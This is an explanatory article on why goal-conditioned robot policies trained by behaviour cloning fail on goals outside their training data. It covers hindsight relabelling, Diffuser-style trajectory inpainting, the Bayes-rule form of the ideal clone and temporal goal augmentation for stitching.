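# Why goal-conditioned policies trained on demonstrations can fail on goals outside their training distribution

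## What a goal-conditioned policy learns from demonstrations

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule, in practice a neural network, that takes the current situation and a requested goal and outputs an action. Robotics researchers often train such policies, including general-purpose ones that take written instructions, by behaviour cloning. A person or a program performs some tasks, a computer records them, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Training measures only how well the policy agrees with the demonstrations, so it does not determine what the policy will do when someone requests a goal that the demonstrations never covered.

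The example here is a robot arm that moves blocks around a table. The state, s, is the situation at one moment, described by the positions of the arm and the blocks or by camera images of them. The action, a, is a small command to the arm. In a simulated pick-and-place task from *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019), an action consists of four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for how far it opens. The goal, g, consists of the three coordinates of the point where the block should end up. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory used as training data. The policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action in state s when the goal is g.

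### The loss and hindsight relabelling

Plain behaviour cloning has no goal in it. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the standard version as a search for the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest total log-probability. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC) adds the goal as a second input. Over N training examples, its loss is

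L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ)

The lower the probability the policy gives the recorded action, the more that example adds to the sum. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. With continuous actions, π is a probability density, but the idea is the same. Ding and colleagues use a simpler, related measure, the squared distance between the action the policy outputs and the recorded one.

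The formula needs a goal for every example, but raw recordings often have none. Hindsight relabelling supplies one by treating a state the arm reached as if it had been the goal all along. For example, suppose a short trajectory has four states. In s₁, the block is at the left edge of the table and the gripper is above it. Action a₁ lowers the gripper, which gives s₂. Action a₂ closes the gripper and carries the block across, so that in s₃ the block hangs over a tray. Action a₃ releases the block, and in s₄ it is in the tray.

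Each action now pairs with every state that came after it. Action a₁ becomes an example of what to do in s₁ when the goal is s₂, s₃ or s₄. Action a₂ yields two examples, with goals s₃ and s₄, and a₃ yields one, for a total of six. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the count for a trajectory of T states as "T choose 2", or T(T − 1)/2. Ten seconds of recording at 30 steps a second, or 300 states, would yield 44,850 examples.

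*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to recordings without task labels. People controlled a simulated robot arm at a desk with a block, a drawer, a sliding door and three buttons, doing whatever they liked. The researchers cut the recordings into random windows of about 32 steps, roughly one second, and used the last state of each window as the goal for every action in it.

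Whether a relabelled example is good depends on what counts as success. Ding and colleagues assume that the expert took close to the fastest route, so every part of it is also close to the fastest way between its own endpoints. Ghosh and colleagues require only that the arm be at the goal when time runs out, so a roundabout route is still a good example. Suppose, though, that the arm was meant to put the block at point B and dropped it at point C. Relabelling turns the recording into a success at reaching C and, as Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, discards the evidence that these were poor actions for reaching B.

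Several well-known methods vary this recipe. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), from Ghosh and colleagues, starts without demonstrations. The current policy attempts some goals, and the algorithm relabels the resulting trajectories, retrains the policy on them and repeats. The Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) replaces the goal state with a desired return (the sum of rewards still to come) and also takes recent states and actions as input. The user sets the return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) got competitive results with a plain two-layer network that takes either a future state or an average return as input. All three methods maximise the likelihood of recorded actions given some outcome that followed them.

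The main alternative uses a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, the value function estimates how likely it is to get there, or how soon. Unlike the GCBC loss, temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the estimate for one state partly on the estimate for the next state, which lets information pass between trajectories that cross.

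### The data as a set of pairs

The GCBC loss contains a term for each recorded combination of state and goal. Combinations missing from the data have no term, so what the policy does there doesn't affect the loss. Its actions there depend on how the network extends the patterns it has fitted. The network may extend them well, but minimizing the loss does not ensure that it will.

Lynch and colleagues therefore define a task as a pair of current state and goal state, and argue that training should cover the space of pairs broadly and densely. Dense coverage is hard to achieve. If the block table had 1,000 distinguishable states, there would be about a million pairs, and a demonstration passing through 100 of those states would cover 4,950 pairs, or about 0.5 per cent. Free play improves coverage. Lynch and colleagues found that, for the same collection time, it reached 4.2 times as many regions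 of the environment as demonstrations of 18 set tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movement. But these figures measure only how many regions were reached, and a dataset can include every region without connecting each one to all the others.

Because of how training examples are made, the data can include a state and a goal without ever pairing them. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which is to pick a trajectory, pick a moment in it, and use a later state from the same trajectory as the goal. Even if a state and a goal are both common in the data, they are never paired if no trajectory visits the state and then the goal. The usual guarantees of supervised learning are for test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, which here is a distribution of state-goal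 pairs.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the GCSL objective leads to a near-optimal policy even from a fixed dataset. The proof assumes that the policy that generated the data has some chance of taking every action, and that the learned policy stays close to the ideal one for every state, goal and time limit. A few hundred purposeful demonstrations fall far short of these conditions.

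### Requests that the demonstrations do not cover

An out-of-distribution request involves a combination of state and goal, or a constraint, that rarely or never appears in the training data. These requests differ in what the data lack. Suppose the demonstrations show the arm carrying blocks from the left edge of the table to the tray, and from the right edge to a shelf.

A user might ask the policy to move a block from the left edge to the shelf, when the demonstrations include both places but never that pairing. The demonstrations may still contain all the movements needed, in separate recordings. Researchers call joining these movements "stitching".

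If the user instead picks a corner of the table where no demonstration put a block, the goal itself is outside the training data, and no combination of segments from the recordings would reach it.

A goal can also be unfamiliar because of how far away it is, even when the state it shows is familiar. A policy that learned from one-second windows, as in the play experiment, was trained only on goals about a second away. An image of four stacked blocks may show an ordinary state of the table that takes a minute of work to reach.

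If a policy takes a return as input, a user can request a better outcome than any in the demonstrations. For example, they could ask for a time of three seconds when the quickest demonstration took eight. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users of Decision Transformers generally set the initial return above the theoretical maximum, which no trajectory in any dataset could reach, to push the model towards high-reward behaviour.

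A written instruction such as "Put the cube in the dish" may be new wording for a task the demonstrations already show. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) treats such purely semantic changes as the easier problem, which a language model can often handle alone, and focuses on requests that change what the robot sees or has to do. An instruction can also keep the old wording but contain a new value, such as a distance the block never moved in the demonstrations. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) tests this case with 20 training specifications and 20 unseen ones in each of 15 task domains.

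A goal can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Every object, container and button appeared in training, and the total number of demonstrations stayed fixed. Policies trained on 4 of the 64 tasks succeeded on 0.83% of attempts at unseen combinations, compared with 23.93% for 8 tasks and 82.29% for 16. So a policy can handle combinations it was never shown, but seeing each part in only one task was not nearly enough.

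A policy may have no input for a constraint, which is worse than the constraint being unfamiliar. Suppose the user wants the arm to put the block in the tray without passing over a cup of coffee. A policy that receives only the state and the block's destination will output the same actions whether or not the user has this constraint. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a task as a distribution of starting states, an instruction and a test of success. The policy receives observations and the instruction but not the test, so a change to the test alone cannot affect its behaviour.

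Wang and colleagues built a case of this kind, in which two objects had to go into different containers. One version of the policy received only the instruction for the current step. While placing the first object, it had no information about where the second would go, so it could not reliably leave that container free, and more demonstrations could not fix this. A policy that also received the later instruction broke the rule much less often, given demonstrations that covered the relevant combinations. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit of their own method, which can use a rule or an abstract objective as a goal only if someone can translate it into observable states, waypoints or checkable properties of a trajectory.

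### Compounding error is a separate problem

Cloned policies also fail on goals that the demonstrations cover well. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, describe this as compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. For example, if a robot arm grips a block slightly off-centre and the block tilts, the camera shows a situation that no demonstrator got into, and the arm's next action is more likely to be wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot is running.

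If a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation ignores compounding because it keeps the error rate at 1% after the first mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that in the worst case, an error rate of ε on the expert's states can lead to as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, one at every step, compared with an average of one if errors were independent.

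Theoretical results on how imitation error grows with task length conflict less than they seem to. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning with the log loss need not get worse as tasks get longer, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies is not too complex. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results assume the policy can match the expert more closely than is possible when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm. They construct problems in which a smooth, simple policy's error grows exponentially with task length, even though the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. In their analysis, sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem.

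Nearly all large robot projects have the policy predict a short run of actions, called a chunk, and execute several of them before taking a new observation. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured 68.9% success for single actions and 89.2% for chunks. Part of that gain comes from less compounding of errors. But demonstrators also pause and rely on memory, which a policy given only the latest image cannot imitate well. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, this affected the best number of actions to execute per chunk considerably more than compounding error did.

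Compounding error builds up over time, whereas an unfamiliar goal can produce a wrong action at the very first step, even when the arm is in a state that appears often in the demonstrations. The two problems also need different remedies. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. This teaches the arm to recover from a bad grip on the way to the tray, but it provides no examples of reaching the far corner of the table unless someone requests that corner while collecting the corrections.

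## Predicting actions as filling in a partly known trajectory

Choosing actions that lead from the current state to a goal resembles inpainting, the photo-editing task of filling in an erased part of a picture so that it fits the rest. Several robotics methods treat reaching a goal as inpainting a trajectory instead of a picture. This view leads to an exact formula for what a perfectly trained clone does when the goal is in the data. It also explains why the data do not determine what the clone does when the goal is missing.

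Take the short recording from the block table, in which the arm picks up a block at the left edge and drops it in a tray. As an array with one column per time step, the recording has a row of states and a row of actions. At the start of a new attempt, only the first state and the goal are known:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | block at left edge | ? | ? | block in tray |
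| Action | ? | ? | ? | – |

Replacing every question mark gives a complete plan. GCBC replaces only the one for the first action. After the arm moves, the policy repeats this from the new state.

### How Diffuser fills in a plan

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that works on the whole array. Diffuser is a diffusion planner, a generative model that produces trajectories by removing noise. In training, the program adds a random amount of noise to the entries of a recorded array and trains a network to predict that noise. To generate a trajectory, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until the array resembles the recordings. Training doesn't use goals, and the network learns an approximation of p(τ), the probability of each complete trajectory τ in the data.

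Many trajectory models predict states in order, from first to last. Diffuser generates all the columns together because, as Janner and colleagues point out, a state on the way to a goal depends on the future as well as the past. In a single denoising step, the network adjusts each column using only nearby columns. Over many steps, the goal's influence spreads back along the array, and the early part of the plan comes to fit the end.

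To plan for a particular request, Diffuser multiplies p(τ) by a second function, h(τ), which depends on the request:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

The sign ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a multiplying constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first factor favours trajectories that look like the data, and the second favours trajectories that meet the request. If the final state must have a certain value, h is infinite for trajectories with that value and zero for all others. It has to be infinite because positions are continuous. Any exact position has probability zero under a smooth distribution, so a finite weight on it alone would have no effect.

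A program cannot multiply by infinity, so Diffuser enforces the request by overwriting the fixed entries with their known values. It first fills the array with noise and writes in the known values. Each denoising step changes every entry, including the fixed ones, so the program writes the known values back in before the next step. At the end, the array contains the current state in its first column and the goal in its last. The arm can carry out the whole plan, or take the first action and plan again.

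Because the goal enters only at this stage, one trained network can handle many kinds of request. A user could also fix a state halfway through the plan, without retraining. In a maze experiment, Janner and colleagues fixed the start and the target and let the network fill in the path. They used the same network when the target changed from episode to episode. The plans may still be poor when the fixed values are unlike anything in the data.

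Planning this way is slow because each plan takes many passes through the network. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising that, instead of starting over. On a simulated walking task, using a tenth of the usual number of denoising steps reduced performance only slightly.

Replacement can also introduce an error that no improvement to the network can remove. *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* (2022), on designing a protein around a fixed fragment, proves this for a version that inserts a noisy copy of the known values at each step, so the unknown entries adapt to the copy instead of the values themselves. Diffuser inserts the exact values, which the proof does not directly cover. A survey, *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), notes that replacement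 gives satisfactory results on images although it does not sample the correct distribution, even approximately. Looking right is enough for an image, but a robot must also be able to carry out the trajectory that replacement fills in.

### Goals as patterns of hidden entries

Some language models are trained to predict words hidden in a sentence. *Uni[MASK]* (Carroll, Paradise et al., 2022) applies this to trajectories. It describes each task as a pattern that specifies which entries the network is given and which it must predict. In behaviour cloning, the network is given the states so far and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Adding the final state to the input makes this goal-conditioned imitation, and adding some states in between provides waypoints. Predicting the next state from a state and an action models how the environment responds.

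Carroll and colleagues trained one network to fill in randomly hidden parts of trajectories. For each piece of trajectory, they drew a probability between 0 and 1 and hid each state and action with that probability. They first tested the network on a four-by-four grid where an agent had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door. A sequence of ten steps can be hidden in about two million different patterns, so any particular pattern rarely appeared in training. The network could still imitate the demonstrator, head for a different goal or reconstruct a likely past.

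Networks trained on a single pattern did poorly on the others. So a request can be unfamiliar because of which entries it specifies, even if every value in it is common in the data. Training on random patterns helps with this, but it doesn't add trajectories that nobody recorded. In a harder maze with continuous movement, it also led to a lower average reward than training only for behaviour cloning (2.19 versus 2.66 with five steps of context). Further training on the cloning pattern raised the 2.19 to 2.67.

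Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoding for Scalable and Generalizable Decision Making*, applied a similar network, MaskDP, to reaching goals. The number of hidden entries placed between the start and the goal sets how many steps the agent has. The researchers compared MaskDP with two ordinary goal-conditioned clones on simulated walking and running bodies, using 300 pairs of start and goal that were 15 to 19 steps apart. MaskDP got closer to the goals than either clone, both when it carried out a whole plan and when it replanned after each action. The researchers took each start and goal from the same held-out trajectory to ensure that the goal was reachable, so they did not test pairs that no trajectory connects.

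Recent robot models use the same idea with camera images. *Unified World Models* (2025) replaces the mask with the amount of noise in each entry. An entry with no noise counts as known, and the model averages over an entry that is pure noise. One network can then predict the next image from an action, or the action from the current and next images. Predicting the action this way is goal-conditioned cloning with a goal one step away.

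*SUAVE* (Syed, Mercat and colleagues, 2026) hides the actions and the goal image together. Its network fills in an image of the scene about a second ahead and five actions that depend on the predicted image. With four denoising steps, this takes 1,030 milliseconds on a real arm.

When the request is a written instruction, as it is here, no column of the array contains a known goal state. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning as In-Painting*, therefore split the problem in two. With o for what the robot observes and I for the instruction, they write

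p(τ, g | o, I) = p(g | o, I) p(τ | g, o, I)

The first factor is a guess at the goal, and the second is a plan for reaching it. Yang and colleagues warn that a planner with an incomplete view of its surroundings tends to hallucinate plans. Their robot takes one step, observes its surroundings again, and then fills in both the goal and the plan again. An unfamiliar instruction can therefore lead the robot to guess the wrong goal before it plans how to get there.

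### Learning the next action directly

The GCBC network outputs probabilities for the next action directly, without building a plan or searching while the robot is running. In principle, it gives the same answer as inpainting. If every way to complete the array were listed with its probability, the probabilities of the completions that begin with a given action would add up to the probability of that action given the start and the goal. The GCBC loss is lowest when the network outputs this probability.

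Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study a family of methods that includes goal-conditioned supervised learning. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, they state that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the policy, training produces the probability of the first action in a stretch of trajectory, given that stretch's first state, its length and the goal it reached. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) derives the same objective in a different way, by showing that GCBC minimises a standard measure of the difference between the policy and the relabelled data.

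The two approaches can be compared closely in robots that execute actions in chunks. The robot is still carrying out one chunk while the computer works out the next, which has to continue smoothly from it. The method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) freezes the actions the robot is already committed to and inpaints the rest while the robot runs. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead gave the network the committed actions as an input during training, much as GCBC gives it the goal.

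In simulation, the trained version solved more tasks than inpainting when the delay was two steps or longer, and very slightly fewer at shorter delays. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two performed about equally well, but the trained version took 108 milliseconds per chunk on average, against 135 for inpainting. The trained version was less flexible, because Black and colleagues had to choose in advance which delays to simulate in training, and the network could use only the committed actions. Inpainting could also give some weight to later actions in the old chunk. GCBC is likewise fast but less flexible, because it is trained only on the kinds of request that relabelling produces.

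The ideal probabilities are the same for GCBC and inpainting if reaching a goal is defined the same way in both. Diffuser places the goal in a particular column of its array, which specifies when the goal should be reached. A GCBC policy that receives no time limit averages over all the delays at which the goal appeared in training. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) defines both the probability of reaching a state after exactly k steps and the probability of reaching it at some point in the future.

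The comparison with pictures is also inexact because a completed trajectory contains states as well as actions, and the robot chooses only the actions. An inpainted plan may show a block bouncing into the tray by luck, which the arm cannot guarantee.

### The formula for the ideal clone

The ideal clone is the policy that GCBC would produce with unlimited data and a network able to fit any pattern. A short derivation gives the probability it assigns to each action. Let β(a | s) be the behaviour prior, how often each action occurs in state s whatever the goal. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that a trajectory in the data reaches g after taking action a in state s, and let p(g | s) be that probability averaged over actions drawn from β(a | s).

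The probability that a trajectory passing through s takes action a and later reaches g can be written in two ways. One starts with the action and the other starts with the goal:

β(a | s) p(g | s, a) = p(g | s) π(a | s, g)

Dividing both sides by p(g | s) gives Bayes' rule for the policy:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, use this rule to explain what imitating relabelled data does. The policy takes the mixture of actions in the data and raises the share of those that the goal often followed. Harutyunyan and colleagues write the same identity as a ratio:

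π(a | s, g) / β(a | s) = p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

If an action doesn't affect the chance of reaching the goal, the ratio is 1 and the action's probability doesn't change. If an action makes reaching the goal twice as likely as usual, the action's probability doubles.

The term p(g | s, a) depends on what the demonstrators did afterwards as well as on what is physically possible. For example, if they gripped blocks by the edge only when moving them to the shelf, the data contain no edge grips that lead to the tray. The ideal clone therefore never uses an edge grip for the tray, even though it might work well. The clone also gives zero probability to any action that no demonstrator took in a given state, as long as some other action taken there led to the goal.

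### An example with two actions

Suppose the arm gives a block a single push, to the left or right of a post, and the block slides until it stops. The goal is a mark on the table. The demonstrators pushed left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. The block stopped on the mark after 20% of the left pushes and 80% of the right ones. In 1,000 demonstrations, that gives:

| Push | Demonstrations | Stopped on the mark | Share of those that stopped there |
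|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 900 | 180 | 69% |
| Right | 100 | 80 | 31% |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 100% |

The formula gives the same result. The probability of reaching the mark under the behaviour prior is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the ideal clone pushes left with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. It succeeds with probability 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 38%. That is better than the behaviour prior's 26% but well below the 80% the arm would achieve by always pushing right.

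Pushing right is four times as likely to work, but the demonstrators pushed left nine times as often, so most of the successful recordings show a push to the left. The clone therefore pushes left more often too, and neither more demonstrations in the same proportions nor a larger network would change this. It would push right more often than left only if the demonstrators had pushed right more than 20% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in general, the ideal clone is at least as good as the behaviour prior at reaching the goal but can do worse than the best policy.

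The best policy here is to always push right, but the loss rules it out. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the 180 recorded pushes to the left. Averaged over the 260 examples for this mark, the loss is about 0.62 for the ideal clone and 0.78 for a policy that copies the behaviour prior.

The arm's success rate also depends on how the program uses the probabilities to choose an action. The 38% figure assumes that the arm chooses at random, pushing left 69% of the time. Many programs take the most probable action instead, as Carroll and colleagues did by default in their grid experiments. The arm would then push left every time and succeed on 20% of attempts, which is worse than ignoring the goal and copying the demonstrators' overall habits.

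### When the goal becomes rare, and then disappears

Suppose the mark is harder to reach, so that the block stops there after only 0.1% of left pushes and 0.4% of right pushes. Both percentages are 200 times smaller than before, so their ratio is unchanged and the ideal clone still pushes left 69% of the time. But 1,000 demonstrations now contain, on average, only 1.3 examples of reaching the mark.

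With so few examples, what the policy learns depends on chance. In about 35% of datasets of this size, exactly one demonstration reaches the mark. If the network fits that example perfectly, it always pushes the same way as that demonstrator. With the original 260 examples, the estimate of 69% would typically have been off by about three percentage points.

In another 27% of datasets, no demonstration reaches the mark at all. The estimated probability of reaching it is then zero after either push, and so is the total, so the formula gives

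π(a | s, g) = 0 / 0

This is undefined, which is different from a probability of zero. Before the division, the equation is 0 = 0 × π(a | s, g), which any policy satisfies. The loss doesn't favour any policy here either, so a network that always pushes left can have exactly the same loss as one that always pushes right.

Mathematical treatments usually set this case aside. Štrupl and colleagues define their policy only where the combination of state, time limit and goal has positive probability. For other combinations, they first leave the policy undefined and later give every action the same probability for convenience in the proofs. *GraphHCA* (2026) applies the rule to agents built on language models, but gives it only for states from which success has positive probability.

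A trained network outputs something for every input, so it cannot leave the case undefined. One network might treat the new mark like the nearest mark in the data. Another might give the goal little weight and fall back on the behaviour prior, pushing left 90% of the time. A third might have learned a trend, such as pushing harder for marks further away, and extend it past the last recorded mark. All three could fit the demonstrations equally well. Which one results from training depends on the network's design, how it represents goals and the details of the training procedure.

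Sometimes the policy extends well to new goals. Positions on a table are continuous, so almost no goal recurs exactly, and even in ordinary use a policy must apply what it learned from nearby goals. If a new mark is a millimetre from a familiar one, the same push will probably work. But if the mark lies beyond every place where a block stopped in the training data, reaching it may take a harder push than any in the data, and the network would produce one only if it happened to continue the right trend.

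Diffusion planners have a similar gap. If no trajectory with positive probability ends at the requested goal, the product p(τ) h(τ) is zero everywhere and cannot be normalized into a probability distribution. The replacement procedure still produces an array with the goal in its last column, whether or not the earlier columns lead there. In one demonstration, Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it produced a V-shaped path by joining two of them where they crossed. They attribute this to each denoising step using only neighbouring columns. The straight paths alone did not determine that result, and a network that processed the whole path at once might have fitted them just as well without producing the V.

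## When start and goal never appear in the same demonstration

Someone can ask a robot to start where one demonstration started and finish where another finished. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *GTI*, tested this with a real robot arm. In one kind of demonstration, the arm took a loaf of bread from the table, put it in a bowl, and put the bowl in an oven. In the other, it took the bread from a covered container, put it in the same bowl, and set the bowl on a plate. A GCBC policy succeeded on 60% of attempts at the first task and 50% at the second. No demonstration went from the table to the plate or from the container to the oven, and the policy failed all 20 attempts at each.

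Both kinds of demonstration include a point where the bread is in the bowl, so joining the first half of one to the second half of the other would solve either new task. Ghugare and colleagues treat this kind of stitching as generalisation to new pairs of state and goal. Researchers also use "stitching" to mean finding a rare short route among many longer ones, or improving repeatedly on the demonstrators' behaviour. A method can have one of these abilities without the others.

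### A five-state example

Ghugare and colleagues explain the problem with an environment that has five states and two actions, up and right. One demonstrator starts in state 2 and always goes up, through state 3 to state 5. Another starts in state 1 and always goes right, through state 3 to state 4. Each provides half of the data, and every trajectory stays in state 4 or 5 once it gets there. The two routes cross at state 3, and hindsight relabelling turns them into six kinds of training example:

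| State | Goal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 4 | right |
| 3 | 4 | right |
| 2 | 3 | up |
| 2 | 5 | up |
| 3 | 5 | up |

Suppose the agent is in state 2 and the user requests state 4. The agent must go up to state 3 and then right. The second step is in the table, so an ideal clone would take it correctly. The first step is missing because no trajectory goes from state 2 to state 4, so the formula for the ideal clone gives 0/0.

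A trained network will still output an action. In the table, every example in state 2 has the action "up", and every example with goal 4 has the action "right". A network that has learned the first pattern will succeed and one that has learned the second will fail, although both fit all six examples perfectly.

Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers on a version of this problem, changing only the random seed, and three reached the goal. By varying the inputs, the researchers found that the output of the three successful networks did not depend on the goal when they were in the starting state. When the other seven were given the requested goal, their output did not depend on the state. The researchers then changed the data so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, and all ten networks failed. In a similar problem with seven states, the same kind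 of change reduced the number of successful networks from ten to zero.

A value function trained by TD learning can solve the five-state problem. For goal 4, it first learns that going right from state 3 reaches the goal, so that action might get a value of 1. Going up from state 2 leads to state 3, so that action gets a slightly reduced version of state 3's value, say 0.9. This works even though the two transitions came from different trajectories.

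### Why more recordings leave the gap open

Let β_h(a | s) be the probability that demonstrator h takes action a in state s. The behaviour prior β(a | s) is the average of β_h(a | s) over the demonstrators who pass through s. In state 3, the prior assigns probability 1/2 to going up and 1/2 to going right.

According to an older theorem that Ghugare and colleagues restate, an agent that followed β would visit each state as often as the demonstrators do on average. But it would not produce the same pairs of state and goal. From state 2, it goes up to state 3 and then turns right half the time, so it often travels from 2 to 4, which neither demonstrator ever does.

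Lemma 4.1 of the paper makes this precise. Imagine stopping an agent at a random moment, with earlier moments more likely. Let p(s) be the probability of finding it in state s, and let p(g | s) be the probability of finding it in g if it started from s. A subscript shows whose behaviour the agent follows. The lemma states that there are sets of demonstrators for which

E_h[p_h(s) p_h(g | s)] ≠ p_β(s) p_β(g | s)

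for some s and g. The left side is an average over the demonstrators, and gives how often hindsight relabelling pairs s with g. The right side gives how often the pair would occur if one agent followed β throughout.

The five-state example proves the lemma. For state 2 and goal 4, the left side is zero. To work out the right side, let γ be the probability that the agent takes another step before the stop. Half of the trajectories start in state 2 and leave it at once, so p_β(2) = (1 − γ)/2. Getting from state 2 to state 4 takes two steps and happens half the time, so p_β(4 | 2) = γ²/2. The product is γ²(1 − γ)/4, or about 2% when γ is 0.9. (The published proof ends with (1 − γ)²/4, apparently an arithmetical slip, but that is also greater than zero.)

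The lemma does not depend on the number of recordings. A million trajectories from the same two demonstrators would all go from 2 to 5 or from 1 to 4, and the left side would still be zero. More data would help only if it included different kinds of trajectories, such as a third person going from 2 to 4 or one of the original demonstrators sometimes changing course at state 3.

The lemma shows only that the usual guarantees of supervised learning do not apply to these pairs. A clone can still get them right, as the three lucky networks did, so Ghugare and colleagues treated the failure of cloning as a hypothesis and tested it in larger environments.

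### Mazes that require stitching

The maze datasets in D4RL, a widely used benchmark for learning from fixed data, were meant to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs in the tests were already in the training set. Each recorded trajectory began in one starting region and ended in one of a few goal regions, and the tests used similar regions. RvS had done well on these datasets, which had seemed to show that supervised learning was enough.

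Another weakness of the D4RL recordings was that the agent's direction of travel depended largely on its location. In the top row of the smallest maze, for instance, the agent always moved right. A policy could learn to move right there without using the goal.

The researchers collected new data in the same mazes. They gave each demonstrator its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others, and chose starts and goals at random within it, so that the recordings showed movement in both directions along a corridor. In the test tasks, the goal was in a different region from the start. The mazes came in three sizes, and in each the agent was either a ball or a simulated four-legged "ant".

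RvS and Decision Transformer, which was given a goal here instead of a return, both struggled with the new pairs. Ghugare and colleagues then trained Decision Transformer on 10 million transitions, ten times as many as before, but its average success rate across the ball mazes barely improved. Adding layers to the original three-layer network had no effect. Success rates were low but usually above zero. The researchers attribute these occasional successes to leftover patterns like those that helped three of the ten networks in the small example.

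Mandlekar and colleagues had seen a clearer version of this result in a simulation with 1,000 demonstrations. Every demonstration went from a top corner of a square to the diagonally opposite bottom corner, through a narrow gap in the middle. GCBC always reached the goal for the demonstrated pairs of corners but never for the other two pairs.

### Adding the missing pairs to the training data

If the trouble is that some pairs have no training examples, one remedy is to make examples for them. Ghugare and colleagues do this with temporal goal augmentation, which adds about five lines of code to an ordinary cloning program:

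1. Before training, sort all the states in the data into groups of nearby states. The researchers used 20 groups for the smallest maze and 80 for the largest.
2. During training, draw an example in the usual way, with a state s, an action a and a later state g as the goal.
3. With a probability of one half, pick another state w from the same group as g. It will often belong to a different trajectory.
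4. Replace g with a random state that came after w in w's trajectory.
5. Train the policy to take action a in state s for this new goal.

In the five-state example, the program might draw state 2, action "up" and goal 3. The other demonstrator also passed through state 3, so w can be state 3 in that trajectory, where the next state is 4. The new example pairs state 2 and goal 4 with the action "up", an entry the table lacked.

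With this change, RvS improved on five of the six mazes. Augmentation raised the supervised methods' performance by up to 2.5 times across ten environments, some of which used images.

The method relies on nearby states being interchangeable, and whether they are depends on how the program measures distance. Ghugare and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states. In a maze, two points on either side of a thin wall are close by this measure, but the route between them may be long. Grouping them together creates examples in which the action does not lead towards the goal. When the researchers grouped states by position alone, performance improved further.

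Their theoretical analysis assumes that the chance of reaching a state changes only gradually with its position:

|p_h(g | s, a) − p_h(w | s, a)| ≤ L ‖g − w‖

Here ‖g − w‖ is the distance between the two states and L is a constant. A wall breaks this assumption unless L is very large. If the assumption holds, the new goals approximate those of an agent that follows one demonstrator and then switches once to another. This procedure would therefore not be enough for a task that requires five such switches.

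Distance is harder to define for images. A picture of a gripper holding a block may differ by only a few pixels from one of the gripper resting against it, but the arm can lift the block only in the first case. Straight-line distance between images still helped RvS on all four image tasks and Decision Transformer on three. One of these tasks required collecting two keys when each recording showed only one.

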